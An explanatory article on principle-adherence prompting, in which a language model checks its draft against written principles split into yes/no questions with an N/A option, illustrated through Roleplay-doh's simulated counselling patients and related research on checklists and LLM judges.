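# Principle-adherence prompting: checking and rewriting language model responses against written principles

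## What problem does principle-adherence prompting address?

Principle-adherence prompting is a method for making a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write text, follow rules written in plain language. The model writes a response, answers yes/no questions about whether the response follows the rules, and rewrites it if any answer is no. *Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) introduced and named the method. Its Stanford University team was building simulated patients for trainee counsellors to practise with. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that played the patients, was given the rules but still failed to follow them fully in about one response in five.

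A principle is a rule that states in plain language how the model should respond. Examples include "Do not employ stereotypes based on race" and an instruction to keep every reply under three sentences. The full list of principles given to a model is called its constitution. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They chose it partly to stress that anyone who deploys a general AI system picks principles to govern it, even if those principles stay hidden.

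The simplest way to use a constitution is single-pass prompting, in which the deployer puts the principles in the prompt and uses the model's first response without checking it. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case. The prompt lists four principles for an assistant, including asking clarifying questions when the right answer depends on missing context and pointing to human experts where relevant. A user then asks where to buy a gun to protect their family. The model's first response says that availability depends on where the user lives, lists the kinds of shop that sell firearms in the United States, and recommends local police or a licensed dealer for further guidance. It never asks where the user lives, but with single-pass prompting the user receives it unrevised.

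### Why people steer with written principles

The main alternative is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on chosen examples so that the wanted behaviour becomes part of its parameters and the prompt no longer has to specify it. In *Reflect*, Bell and colleagues judge that the usual forms of fine-tuning best suit well-resourced engineering teams who want to instil fairly general principles, such as helpfulness, once and before a wide release. A hospital or school, by contrast, has principles particular to the place, and its staff may want to change them after a week of use.

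Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* that retraining for each change can be slow and expensive, and may mean starting the later stages of training from scratch. They add that for many closed commercial models, the system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployer places before the conversation) may be the only tool available. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and even active customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Anyone with the skill and the data can still fine-tune a model whose weights are public, but many deployers have neither.

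A person with no technical training can write a principle, read it back, and delete it if it works badly. But putting a principle in a prompt only makes the wanted behaviour more likely. Single-pass prompting has no step that detects when the model fails to follow a principle or applies it in the wrong place.

### Two earlier uses of critique and revision

The idea of having a model criticise and correct its own response has two main sources, and they used it at different moments.

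Constitutional AI used critique and revision to make training data. Bai and colleagues started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to draw out harmful answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. The researchers then asked it to identify what was harmful or illegal in its answer, and it wrote that hacking into someone's network invades their privacy and may be illegal. Finally, they asked it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer advised against the hacking. They ran four rounds of critique and revision for each of about 183,000 requests, drawing one of 16 principles about harm at random for each round. They fine-tuned a model on the revised answers, then trained it further on an AI model's judgements of which of two answers was less harmful.

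The critique happens during training, so users of the finished model don't see it, and changing the principles requires new training. Each round also used a single principle, so the model never had to check one response against its whole constitution. It was also unclear how much the critiques helped. Smaller models revised better after writing one, but for large models the gain over asking directly for a revision was hardly noticeable, and the largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated.

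Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, moved critique and revision to the moment of answering, with no training. One model writes a draft, writes feedback on it, and then uses the feedback to improve it. The model repeats this process until it finds nothing more to change or reaches a limit, which was four rounds in their experiments. In one example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis, and the model's draft says that it must be a great way to socialise. In its feedback, the model notes that the draft gives no information about the game and doesn't address what the user might need. Its next version describes the sport and asks whether the user has played before.

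Madaan and colleagues compared this loop with ordinary one-step generation on seven tasks, using GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average, but the gains varied widely by task. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while its mathematics score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The researchers attributed the small gain in mathematics to the feedback step, because the models could seldom tell that a chain of reasoning contained a mistake. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good.

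Writing a sentence that contains up to 30 given concepts is probably the closest of the seven tasks to following a constitution. GPT-4's score on it rose from 15% to 45%. Madaan and colleagues suggest that a first attempt has many chances to miss a concept and that later rounds let the model fix the omissions. A missing word is also easy to spot once the sentence is written. Whether a breach of a principle is as easy to spot depends on the principle, and the ones counsellors write are much vaguer than a list of words.

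### Simulated patients with expert principles

Trainee counsellors learn partly by role-play, and a language model can play the patient at any hour. But when GPT-4 was given only a description of the case, counsellors found it too articulate, too forthcoming about its problems and too ready to accept help to be convincing. One said that getting real patients to share is "as challenging as pulling teeth". Fine-tuning on real therapy sessions was not feasible because privacy concerns make transcripts very hard to obtain, and collecting enough expert ratings to train on would have been tedious and costly. The counsellors knew how patients behave, but few of them knew how to write a prompt.

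Roleplay-doh lets a counsellor shape a simulated patient by commenting on its replies. The counsellor describes a case, then talks to the patient as the helper. After any reply, the counsellor can praise it, criticise it or write a better one. Louie and colleagues adopted this way of collecting feedback from a Google chatbot tool described in *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023). A language model turns the comment into a general principle, which the counsellor can edit. The tool can then replace the last reply with one generated under the updated set of principles, or constitution.

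The instructions for this conversion include an example in which a helper assures an exhausted patient that they are capable and energetic, and the patient thanks the helper and says they feel much better. The comment is that a patient should not agree so quickly, since cheerful remarks do not work at once. The resulting principle is that the patient should respond hesitantly to encouragement and doubt its significance. From then on, GPT-4 writes the patient's next line using the case description, the constitution and the conversation so far.

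In the main study, 25 counsellors produced 123 principles in this way, between one and ten for each patient, with a median of five. Twelve patients had principles to look actively for solutions, while three had principles to share feelings and leave solutions alone. Such conflicts are another reason to keep the principles in the prompt, where each patient can have its own. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) later used three of the best-rated patients, running on the later model GPT-4o, in a randomised study of 94 novice counsellors. Those who practised with automated feedback became better at reflecting back what the patient had said and at asking questions, while those who practised without it did not.

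### The pilot

The first version of Roleplay-doh used single-pass prompting. Six counsellors with experience on 7 Cups, an online peer-support platform, tested it. They found the tool easy to use but were unsure what counted as a "realistic" patient, since real patients differ so much. The researchers therefore asked later participants to recreate a difficult case from their own past. The more persistent problem was that GPT-4 did not reliably follow the principles.

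To find out how often this happened, the researchers picked four of the patients the counsellors had created. One felt abandoned after the holidays and was not speaking to their parents. Another was a student with social anxiety. The other two were both described as lonely after work and wanting to find a partner, but their constitutions came from different counsellors. Four co-authors each talked with all four patients, producing 16 conversations and 276 responses. One co-author rated each response on how well it followed the principles and suited the dialogue, using a five-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". Of the 276 responses, 55 (20%) were rated "moderately" or lower.

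That comes to between three and four weak responses in an average conversation of about 17, enough for a trainee to notice in every session. The figure is rough. Only one person rated each response, so there is no measure of agreement, and the raters had helped design the tool. "Moderately" satisfying counted as falling short, and a stricter or looser cut-off would have changed the percentage. The sample was also narrow, with only four patients, all lonely or anxious. The figure also applies to only one model, and most researchers can no longer repeat the pilot exactly because OpenAI set October 2026 as the final shutdown date for the version of GPT-4 Turbo that the team appears to have used. The pilot remains useful for the kinds of error Louie and colleagues found in the 55 responses. They describe three, but don't say how common each was.

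### Three kinds of error

Some responses failed because the model had too many requirements to satisfy at once, either because the constitution was long or because a single principle contained several requirements. In a short example from the paper, a principle requires the patient to respond in short sentences and avoid terms like "anxious". The reply "I'm anxious" meets only the first requirement. The counsellors' own principles sometimes had many more. One of those written for the second lonely patient required complete thoughts, sentences of varying length, no ellipses, no overdramatic or figurative language, and text abbreviations such as "lol" where they would sound natural.

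A little arithmetic shows how quickly such demands add up. Suppose that a model meets any single demand 98% of the time and that its failures are independent of one another. The chance that it meets ten demands together is then

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82,

so nearly one response in five breaks something, even though the model looks almost perfect on each demand taken alone. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, and nobody measured the rate for single demands in the pilot, so this is only an illustration. Newer models have not escaped the effect at larger scales: with 80 rules in force at once, far more than any counsellor wrote, Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, got no fully compliant response from any of five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.

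Other responses broke no principle and were still wrong for the conversation. In the middle of one exchange, the patient began a reply with "Hi, A. Yes that's exactly what I mean", as if the two had only just met. No counsellor had thought to forbid such greetings, so a check that covered only the counsellor's principles would pass this response. People write principles about the faults they have noticed, so a constitution always leaves out much that any speaker takes for granted.

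The remaining errors came from conditional principles, which apply only in certain situations. One such principle is to respond to encouraging words with hesitancy, but GPT-4 sometimes followed it when the counsellor had offered no encouragement. For example, a counsellor might ask how long the patient has felt this way, and the patient might respond by doubting praise that the counsellor never gave.

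Conditional principles are common in Roleplay-doh because Louie and colleagues wanted the conversion step to produce principles that specify what should happen and when, and that apply beyond the conversation in which the complaint arose. Both principles for the patient who felt abandoned after the holidays begin with "When". The condition is needed because it keeps a complaint about one reply from distorting all the others. But it also means that a careless check can introduce the error it is meant to catch. If a check tests only whether the response shows hesitancy, a sensible answer to a neutral question would fail, and the rewrite would add hesitancy where none belonged.

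### The method in outline

Principle-adherence prompting runs Self-Refine's sequence of draft, feedback and rewrite once for each response, and adds steps aimed at these errors. GPT-4 first writes a draft from the patient's description, the constitution and the conversation so far. In a second call, the model turns the principles into adherence questions, which are yes/no questions worded so that yes means the response complies, and splits each compound principle into several questions. It also adds a few questions about ordinary dialogue, such as whether the reply answers what the counsellor asked, to catch awkwardness that no principle covers. In a third call, the model acts as the checker. It starts with the applicability check, marking as N/A any question that doesn't bear on the present situation, and then answers the rest with yes or no. If any answer is no, it writes a new response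 meant to satisfy every question that applies. Otherwise, the trainee sees the draft unchanged.

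## How is a compound principle split into yes/no questions?

In Roleplay-doh, GPT-4 splits compound principles into yes/no questions, following instructions that Louie and colleagues refined on 20 faulty responses from their early tests. Before each reply from the patient, GPT-4 receives the constitution, the counsellor's latest message and the draft reply, and returns a list of questions. It doesn't receive the patient's description or the earlier conversation. The researchers kept this call separate from the checking call because the length of the input could affect how reliably GPT-4 answered the questions.

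### The rewriting rules

A principle with a condition becomes one question that covers both the condition and the behaviour. In the instructions' example, a patient who receives advice should be agreeable and open to it. The first part of the question is "Did the patient receive advice or suggestions from the therapist?" The second part begins with "If so" and covers whether the response is agreeable and open to the therapist's ideas. Because the question includes the condition, the checker can answer N/A when the therapist has given no advice.

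A principle with several parts becomes several questions. The principle about short sentences and words like "anxious" becomes two questions, one about whether the patient's sentences are short and one about whether the reply keeps clear of words such as "anxious" and "depressed". If the draft is "I'm anxious", the answers are yes and no, so GPT-4 has to replace the word but doesn't have to shorten the sentence. A good rewrite might be "My stomach's in knots." A single question covering both demands would also be answered no, but that answer wouldn't show which demand the draft had missed. Splitting doesn't make a vague principle more precise, so the checker still has to decide whether "nervous" is a term like "anxious" and how short a short sentence is.

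GPT-4 must also word every question so that "yes" is the good answer. A single "no" triggers a rewrite, so a question worded the wrong way round would send good drafts to be rewritten and let bad ones through. The instructions' example turns "Avoid using metaphors" into "Does the response not use metaphors?", which is slightly risky because in ordinary English "no" can mean that the response has no metaphors. "Does the response avoid metaphors?" would be safer.

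Under the remaining rule, once GPT-4 has turned a conditional principle into an "if so" question, it must not split that question further. The instructions give no reason for this, but an example suggests one.

In the same call, GPT-4 also writes up to four questions of its own. Two can be general, such as whether the reply is relevant, and two can address particular faults in the draft.

### A condition with two demands

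Suppose a counsellor writes the principle "When the counsellor suggests an activity, doubt that it would help and name a practical obstacle." Under the rules, it becomes one question: "Did the counsellor suggest an activity? If so, does the response doubt that it would help and name a practical obstacle?"

A careful split would produce two questions, one about doubt and one about an obstacle, each repeating the condition that the counsellor suggested an activity. A careless split would move the condition into a separate third question. The table shows the correct answers to both versions for three drafts.

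| Situation and draft | One question (the rules) | Three questions (careless split) | Two questions (careful split) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The counsellor asks how long this has gone on; the draft is "Since March." | N/A | no, no, no | N/A, N/A |
| The counsellor suggests a walking group; the draft is "I don't think that'd help." | no | yes, yes, no | yes, no |
| The counsellor suggests a walking group; the draft is "I doubt it'd help, and I work evenings." | yes | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes |

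With the careless split, a good answer to a neutral question gets three noes. This is the misapplied condition from the pilot, which the ban is probably meant to prevent.

The second draft shows the drawback of the ban. The correct answer to the single question is "no", which doesn't identify the missing half. The checker also has to justify its answers, so its justification may name the obstacle, but the "no" alone gives the rewrite little to go on. The checker might also answer "yes" because the patient did express doubt, which would give credit for half a principle, the mistake that splitting should prevent. The careful split avoids both problems by adding one question, but the rules don't allow it.

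Principles of this form are common. Of the seven typical principles that Louie and colleagues print from their main study, six begin with "When", and at least three of those six contain two demands. Under one of them, the patient should reveal little when feeling overwhelmed and also sound sceptical about seeking help. The ban therefore leaves some of the counsellors' typical principles unsplit.

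Other principles fit the rules badly. One pilot patient was supposed to speak in one to three sentences, but could go on for longer when telling a story, and should then be openly self-critical. This principle combines a default, an exception, and a requirement that applies only to the exception. Read literally, the rules would turn all of it into one long question.

No step checks the questions either. GPT-4 has to follow the rewriting rules in a single pass, just as it had to follow the counsellors' principles in the pilot. It also writes new questions for every reply, at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in its choice of words. It may therefore split the same principle into two questions for one reply and three for the next. Louie and colleagues later tested a version of the method without question rewriting, but the counsellors ranked the replies, not the questions.

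### Why smaller questions should be easier to judge

An overall verdict on a response combines many judgements. *SESSE* (2026), which describes a method for judging responses with a language model, argues that when two judges give different overall verdicts, nothing shows which judgements they disagreed on. If they answer a list of narrow questions instead, a person can inspect the particular questions on which they disagree. Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026), in *Prosa*, a test of chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese, add that only a strong model can reliably weigh many qualities and turn them into one number. A weaker model may be able to answer a narrow question, because it requires a judgement about only one thing.

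More questions also give the checker more chances to answer "no" by mistake, which matters when any "no" triggers a rewrite. If a checker wrongly answers "no" to 2% of the questions that deserve a "yes", and its mistakes are independent, it would send about 6% of faultless drafts for rewriting when it uses three questions and about 18% when it uses ten. Splitting therefore helps only if the smaller questions are so much easier to answer correctly that this makes up for their number.

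Accuracy also depends on which text the judge splits. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference fully supported, partly supported or didn't support the candidate. In one dataset, half of the candidates left out half of the reference's content. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of these incomplete answers when it split the candidate into claims and checked each one, and 87% when it split the reference and looked for each claim in the candidate. Across three judge models, splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points more accurate than a single overall judgement, and used 28–29% more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

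A list of claims taken from the candidate leaves out anything the candidate omits. Roleplay-doh splits the principles, which serve as the reference, so its list includes an entry for a missing obstacle or detail. Zhang's result probably overstates the benefit for principles. Zhang made the incomplete answers by dropping items from a list, so looking for each item was almost exactly the right test, but a principle like "sound sceptical" is not that kind of item.

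### Checklists against a single overall score

Most direct tests of yes/no splitting concern checklists that a model writes to evaluate a response. The model has to infer from the user's request what a good response needs. In Roleplay-doh, the counsellor has already written that down, but the checker answers yes/no questions in both cases.

An early version was TICK, which Cook and colleagues introduced in 2024. A model wrote two to eight questions for each request and answered them for a given response. It could then use the answers to revise the response over several rounds. Cook and colleagues found that the checklists brought the model's evaluations closer to people's, according to Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*

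Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, rebuilt TICK with newer models, using GPT-5 mini to write the questions and GPT-5 to answer them. They tested it on 100 pairs of responses, each with one preferred and one rejected. The preferred response got a larger share of yes answers in 75 pairs, a smaller share in 10, and an equal share in 15. But Zhou and Tan did not also have GPT-5 pick the better response in each pair without a checklist, so the test doesn't show whether the checklist improved its judgments.

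Furuhashi and colleagues tested eight models as judges, both without a checklist and with checklists written in six different ways. When choosing the better of two responses, six of the eight models did worst without a checklist. When scoring a single response from 1 to 5, the results were inconsistent, and half of the models agreed with people less when they used the plainest type of checklist than when they used none.

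The researchers then removed questions one at a time, using a small model as the judge. In the checklists that had made scores worse, about 40% of the questions moved the model's score away from the human score, usually only slightly. But the researchers read a sample of these harmful questions and judged more than 85% sensible. They partly blamed the human scores, since even the expert raters agreed only moderately with one another.

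Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared the two formats on responses from the same scoring dataset. Experts had given each response an overall score and answered yes/no questions about each part of the request. The researchers had two models do both and measured their agreement with the experts using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the responses identically and about 0 when they are unrelated.

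| Judge model | Overall score | Yes/no questions, one per call | Yes/no questions, all in one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.470 | 0.445 | 0.166 |

Splitting lowered the agreement slightly when the model answered each question in a separate call, and drastically when it answered them all together. In the combined calls, the models were heavily biased towards yes. Roleplay-doh may have the same problem because its checker also answers every question in one call, and a checker biased towards yes lets bad drafts through. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less biased.

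Huynh and colleagues found that when GPT-4o graded student essays with a complicated overall scoring guide, it usually agreed with people more closely on separate qualities than on the overall score. With two simpler guides, agreement was usually closer on the overall score. This fits the idea that splitting helps most when the original instruction has many parts.

The choice of questions has the largest effects. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, had GPT-4o choose the better of two answers in 350 difficult pairs. It was right 55.6% of the time without a checklist, 42.9% with a checklist written from the request alone, and 66.8% with a checklist whose writer had also seen sample responses.

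The researchers' full method reached 73.3%. It splits any question that more than two of eight sample responses pass, because the researchers consider such a question too broad to separate good responses from bad ones. It also drops questions that overlap or that favour a weaker model's answers. Roleplay-doh splits a principle wherever it contains several demands, whether or not the resulting questions separate good responses from bad ones.

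Roleplay-doh avoids the worst version of this problem. Its principles come from a counsellor, so the model doesn't have to guess what matters. But GPT-4 also adds up to four questions of its own, and for those it does have to guess, much as it did when the checklists made its judgements worse.

### What splitting can lose

Huynh and colleagues suggest that the yes/no questions may have done worse because they all count equally, so a response that misses the main point loses no more than one that misses a detail. That can be only part of the explanation, because they were comparing the models' yes/no answers with the experts' answers to the same questions. Still, yes/no answers don't show which failures matter more. In Roleplay-doh, a "no" about a stray metaphor triggers a rewrite, just as a "no" about the patient suddenly feeling cured does.

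A method that produces a score can put the weights back. AutoChecklist includes this formula:

score = (sum of the weights of the questions answered yes) ÷ (sum of all the weights).

If the main demand has a weight of 90 and a detail has a weight of 10, a response that misses only the detail scores 0.9. With equal weights, it would score 0.5.

Choosing the weights well seems to add little, however. Shen and colleagues were concerned about counting overlapping questions twice, which they compare to a doctor treating two blood tests that both detect inflammation as separate findings. GPT-4o's accuracy was 70.0% with equal weights, 72.4% with weights that the model chose, and 73.3% with weights that corrected for the overlap. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same correction in place of model-chosen weights with two other judges. Accuracy fell by 1 point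 for one and rose by 0.3 points for the other.

The relation between the parts is harder to recover after a split. One counsellor wanted the patient to go along with a suggested activity and sound ready to start, despite some initial hesitation. Splitting this principle gives separate questions about whether the patient agrees, sounds ready and hesitates. The reply "Sure, let's start. Actually, no, I can't do this" arguably passes all three, but it ends in refusal, when the patient was meant to get past the hesitation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes instructions meant to prevent this. They warn the model that writes the criteria not to check only whether A and B appear, and they require some criteria about whether the parts connect and support one another. Roleplay-doh's rewriting rules contain nothing similar.

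Splitting a principle can also hide the purpose its parts serve, and Qian and colleagues measured how much that matters. They took responses that met every item on an expert's checklist and made small edits so that each response broke one or more known items. Two judge models then had to identify all the broken items and no others. The judges saw either each item alone or each item with the broader headings above it, which show what the item is for. The headings improved accuracy in all six comparisons, by between 0.5 and 4.3 points, but the best result was only 42%.

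Qian and colleagues also tried having the judge check the broad headings first and then examine only the branches that seemed faulty. In all six comparisons, this did worse than using no headings, by up to 7.5 points, because when the judge wrongly passed a heading, it missed every fault under it.

The headings suggest printing the original principle beside each question in principle-adherence prompting. Roleplay-doh's checking prompt has slots for the questions, the patient's description and the conversation, but none for the original principles, so the checker may be given "Does the response use short sentences?" without the principle it came from. Including the principle would add a few words to the prompt and restore some of the context, though nobody has tested this change in Roleplay-doh.

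### QA-LIGN

*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) describes the most elaborate version of the idea, a model-training system built on three principles: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini divided the principles into 40 narrower dimensions and wrote 167 questions, which the researchers lightly edited. Of these, 42 are true/false gates that check for serious violations, and the other 125 are answered with a grade from A to F.

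One dimension of harmlessness covers physical harm, and its gate is "Does the response avoid providing specific steps or tools to cause harm?" One of its graded questions is "How effectively does the response guide the person to better, safer options?" The judge can mark a question as not applicable. Unlike Roleplay-doh's questions, these are fixed, so a developer can read and correct them before use.

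The scoring restores some of the weight that a plain list loses. An A is worth 1, a B 0.5, a C 0.1, a D −0.5 and an F −1. If a response fails any gate in a dimension, that dimension scores −1. Otherwise the dimension takes its lowest grade, so a good grade on one question can't hide a bad one on another. Each principle's score is the average of its dimensions, and the total is

r = min(harmlessness, (helpfulness + honesty + harmlessness) / 3).

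In a simplified case, each principle has two dimensions. A draft passes the gate for one harmlessness dimension with grades of A, A and B, which gives a score of 0.5. It fails the gate for the other, which scores −1, so harmlessness averages −0.25. If helpfulness is 0.75 and honesty is 1, the mean of the three principles is 0.5. The total is the smaller of −0.25 and 0.5, so the draft scores −0.25 even though it is helpful and honest.

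Dineen and colleagues say that a single safety violation caps the total in this way, but the cap is looser than this suggests when all 14 harmlessness dimensions apply. A response that fails one gate and scores 1 on the other 13 dimensions still gets (13 − 1) / 14 ≈ 0.86 for harmlessness, because averaging dilutes the one serious violation.

The researchers used these scores to train a small Llama model that other developers had modified to comply with harmful requests. They first trained it on 500 examples to write a draft, a brief reflection and a revision. They then trained it on 1,600 harmful requests, with rewards based on the scores of the draft and the revision, plus a large bonus for improvement. They used the same uncensored model as the judge because models with safety training often refused to assess harmful text.

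They compared the result with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The figures below are percentages, and lower is better in every row.

| Measure | QA-LIGN, 100 steps | DPO, 100 steps | DPO, 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, six general safety tests | 18.7 | 34.9 | 18.4 |
| Unsafe responses, seven sets of attacks designed to defeat safeguards | 51.8 | 67.3 | 43.0 |
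| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.67 | 4.8 | 6.5 |

With the same number of training steps as DPO, QA-LIGN produced a safer model that refused fewer harmless requests. With eight times as many steps, DPO matched it on the general tests and beat it on the attacks, but still refused more harmless requests. Scores on mathematics, science and common-sense questions did not get worse.

The same number of training steps can still require different amounts of computation. Each QA-LIGN step used 16 requests with five attempts at each, so asking all 167 questions about every attempt takes 167 × 5 × 16 = 13,360 judgements. Scoring both the draft and the revision doubles that. The results also don't isolate the effect of splitting, because the researchers didn't train a model in the same way with one overall score from the same judge. The improvement could have come from the practice at revising or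 from the reinforcement learning.

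## How does the method decide that a principle does not apply?

The checker can answer an adherence question with yes, no, or N/A ("not applicable"). It needs the third answer because many principles apply only under certain conditions, and some conditions are much harder to judge than others.

### Kinds of condition

Roleplay-doh's way of collecting feedback comes from ConstitutionMaker. While designing that tool, Petridis and colleagues asked eight professionals at a large technology company to write principles for chatbots of their choice. The chatbots included a chemistry tutor, a travel agent and the manager of a role-playing game. The researchers collected 79 principles and sorted them by when they apply.

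Unconditional principles apply to every reply. They give the bot a personality ("Act grumpy all the time"), keep it to one subject or set the form of its answers. Whether a conditional principle applies depends on the conversation so far, the user's latest message or what the bot is about to do. Some also take several replies to fulfil. The table gives an example of each kind and lists the text a checker would have to read.

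| Kind of principle | Example | What the checker has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Limit responses to 20 words | The draft |
| Depends on what the bot is about to do | When listing suggestions, use free text, not bullet points | The draft |
| Depends on the user's latest message | If the user mentions last night's cuisine, recommend a different one | The latest message and the draft |
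| Depends on the whole conversation | Write an itinerary once the user has given all the necessary information | The whole conversation and the draft |
| Takes several replies to fulfil | Put small obstacles in the player's way, so that the first attempt fails | The whole conversation, the draft and later replies |

A checker that can read the conversation can judge a single reply against every kind of principle except those that take several replies to satisfy. In the role-playing game, it can detect a breach if the player succeeds at the first attempt. But if the player fails, it can't yet determine whether the bot will ever let them succeed. Some counsellors using Roleplay-doh also wrote principles of this kind, asking for patients who show more insight over time. The checker can compare a reply with earlier ones, but it can't determine from such a principle how much insight that reply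 should contain.

Conditions about what the patient is about to say are especially common in Roleplay-doh. All six of the typical principles that begin with "When" refer to what the patient is discussing or expressing, such as feeling stuck or defeated. Whether they apply therefore depends partly on the draft, so the check can miss a bad reply. For example, under one principle, a patient who expresses feelings of being overwhelmed should reveal little. If the draft has the patient sound cheerful and reveal everything, the condition is false and N/A is the correct answer, though the counsellor would probably object to the reply.

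### What the N/A answer does

Louie and colleagues illustrate the N/A answer with a principle that the patient should show willingness to take part in a suggested activity by affirming the proposal. The principle is a shortened version of one written for the student with social anxiety in the pilot. It contains no "when" or "if", so GPT-4 has to identify "a suggested activity" as a condition before it can generate the question "Did the counsellor suggest an activity? If so, does the response affirm the proposal?"

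Suppose the counsellor has just proposed a breathing exercise. If the draft is "Okay, we can try that," the answer is yes, but if it is "I've been like this since school," the answer is no and GPT-4 rewrites it. If the counsellor has only asked how classes went this week and the draft is "I skipped two of them," the answer is N/A because nobody has suggested an activity. That draft does not need rewriting unless another answer is no.

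If the checker could answer only yes or no, it could easily answer no here, since "I skipped two of them" doesn't affirm any proposal. That answer would be literally correct, but it would make GPT-4 rewrite a good reply. The new version might be "I skipped two, but sure, I'm ready to try that," in which the patient agrees to something nobody suggested.

With several conditional principles, a checker that took every question literally would find at least one behaviour missing from almost every reply. Suppose a constitution has five such principles, and each has a condition that holds in one reply out of four, independently of the others. All five conditions hold in only 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001 of replies. In the rest, at least one principle does not apply, and the checker would mark its behaviour as missing unless the draft happened to show it anyway.

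C stands for the condition (the counsellor suggested an activity), and A stands for the required behaviour (the patient affirms the proposal).

| C | A | Literal answer to "Does the response do A?" | "If C then A" in classical logic | Answer with N/A allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes | true | yes |
| true | false | no | false | no |
| false | true | yes | true | N/A |
| false | false | no | true | N/A |

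In classical logic, "if C then A" is true whenever C is false. A checker could therefore answer yes when a principle's condition isn't met, which would leave the draft unchanged, just as N/A does. But N/A gives the model a natural answer in cases where it might otherwise say no because the draft doesn't do A.

The difference also matters when measuring adherence. If the counsellor suggests an activity in 10 exchanges out of 100 and the patient affirms five of the suggestions, the patient follows the principle in half of the exchanges where it applies. Counting the other 90 exchanges as adherent would raise the figure to 95%.

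Answering N/A avoids rewriting a good draft to fit a principle that doesn't apply, but it doesn't catch a draft that already misapplies one. In the pilot, for example, the patient responded with hesitancy although the counsellor had offered no encouragement. The correct answer to the question about encouragement is then N/A, so the misplaced hesitancy passes. To rule it out, the principle would have to specify that the patient should hesitate *only* when encouraged. The checker could still catch the mistake, because its instructions include a standing question about whether the response is consistent with the conversation, and GPT-4 may have added one about relevance.

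### Skipping too much and enforcing too much

If the checker wrongly answers N/A, a principle that applies goes unenforced. Unless another answer is no, the trainee then sees the same draft that single-pass prompting would have produced, and the extra calls are wasted. If the checker wrongly treats a principle as applicable, a yes does no harm, but a no sends a possibly good draft for rewriting, and the trainee may see a worse response than with no check.

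In Roleplay-doh, Louie and colleagues tell the checker to answer N/A whenever "any part of the question is not relevant" to the situation, which favors skipping principles. This works for a question with one condition and one demand. But when one part of a longer question doesn't apply, the checker can skip a demand that does.

The lonely patient had to speak in one to three sentences, except when telling a story. If GPT-4 turns that principle into one long question and the draft contains no story, the part about stories is irrelevant. The checker may then answer N/A, which would leave the length limit unenforced in the replies it was written for.

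The student with social anxiety had a similar principle, that when discussing future events that cause anxiety, the student should describe specific scenarios and imagine using the techniques learned. Early in a conversation the student hasn't learned any techniques, so the checker may also skip the requirement to describe specific scenarios.

The counsellor gets no warning of such a loss. The checker has to justify its answers, but an N/A never leads to a rewrite, and the trainee sees only the reply. Louie and colleagues could have avoided the problem by allowing N/A only when the condition is false, or by splitting the question and repeating the condition in each part.

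An inapplicable principle can also affect a rewrite. If the answer to another question is no, the instructions call for a new response that ideally satisfies all of the questions, and they don't exempt those marked N/A. The words "if so" in the question are then the only indication that GPT-4 should leave the behaviour out.

### How well do models recognise when a rule applies?

Even small models can usually apply a clear-cut condition correctly. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) told three open models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, to output "dog" if a number was greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise. They gave the models eight worked examples and repeated the test in six languages. The models were right 93–100% of the time.

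The researchers then copied the models' internal activity at a middle layer from one prompt to another. The answer nearly always flipped when the prompts differed in whether the number was above 5, but almost never when they differed only in which animal went with large numbers. So at that layer, the models had computed whether the condition held but not yet the answer. Whether a number is above 5 is a much clearer condition than whether a counsellor's remark counts as encouragement.

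Models did far worse on instructions from real applications. For *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected 707 instructions for AI agents, averaging nearly 12 constraints each. One of their examples of a conditional constraint is to include a certain keyword if the output exceeds 100 words. GPT-4o satisfied 58.0% of the constraints stated plainly but only 35.1% of the conditional ones. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the 15 models on conditional constraints, satisfied 41.5% of them.

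A model can fail a conditional constraint because it misjudged the condition or because it couldn't carry out the demand. To tell these apart, Qi and colleagues took the conditional constraints that four of the models had failed, removed the conditions and made the demands compulsory. The model then succeeded in more than 30% of cases, so the researchers attributed those original failures to the condition. The true share may be smaller, because removing the condition also makes a demand shorter and more prominent. In most of the remaining cases, an applicability check would not have helped, since the model failed even without a condition to judge.

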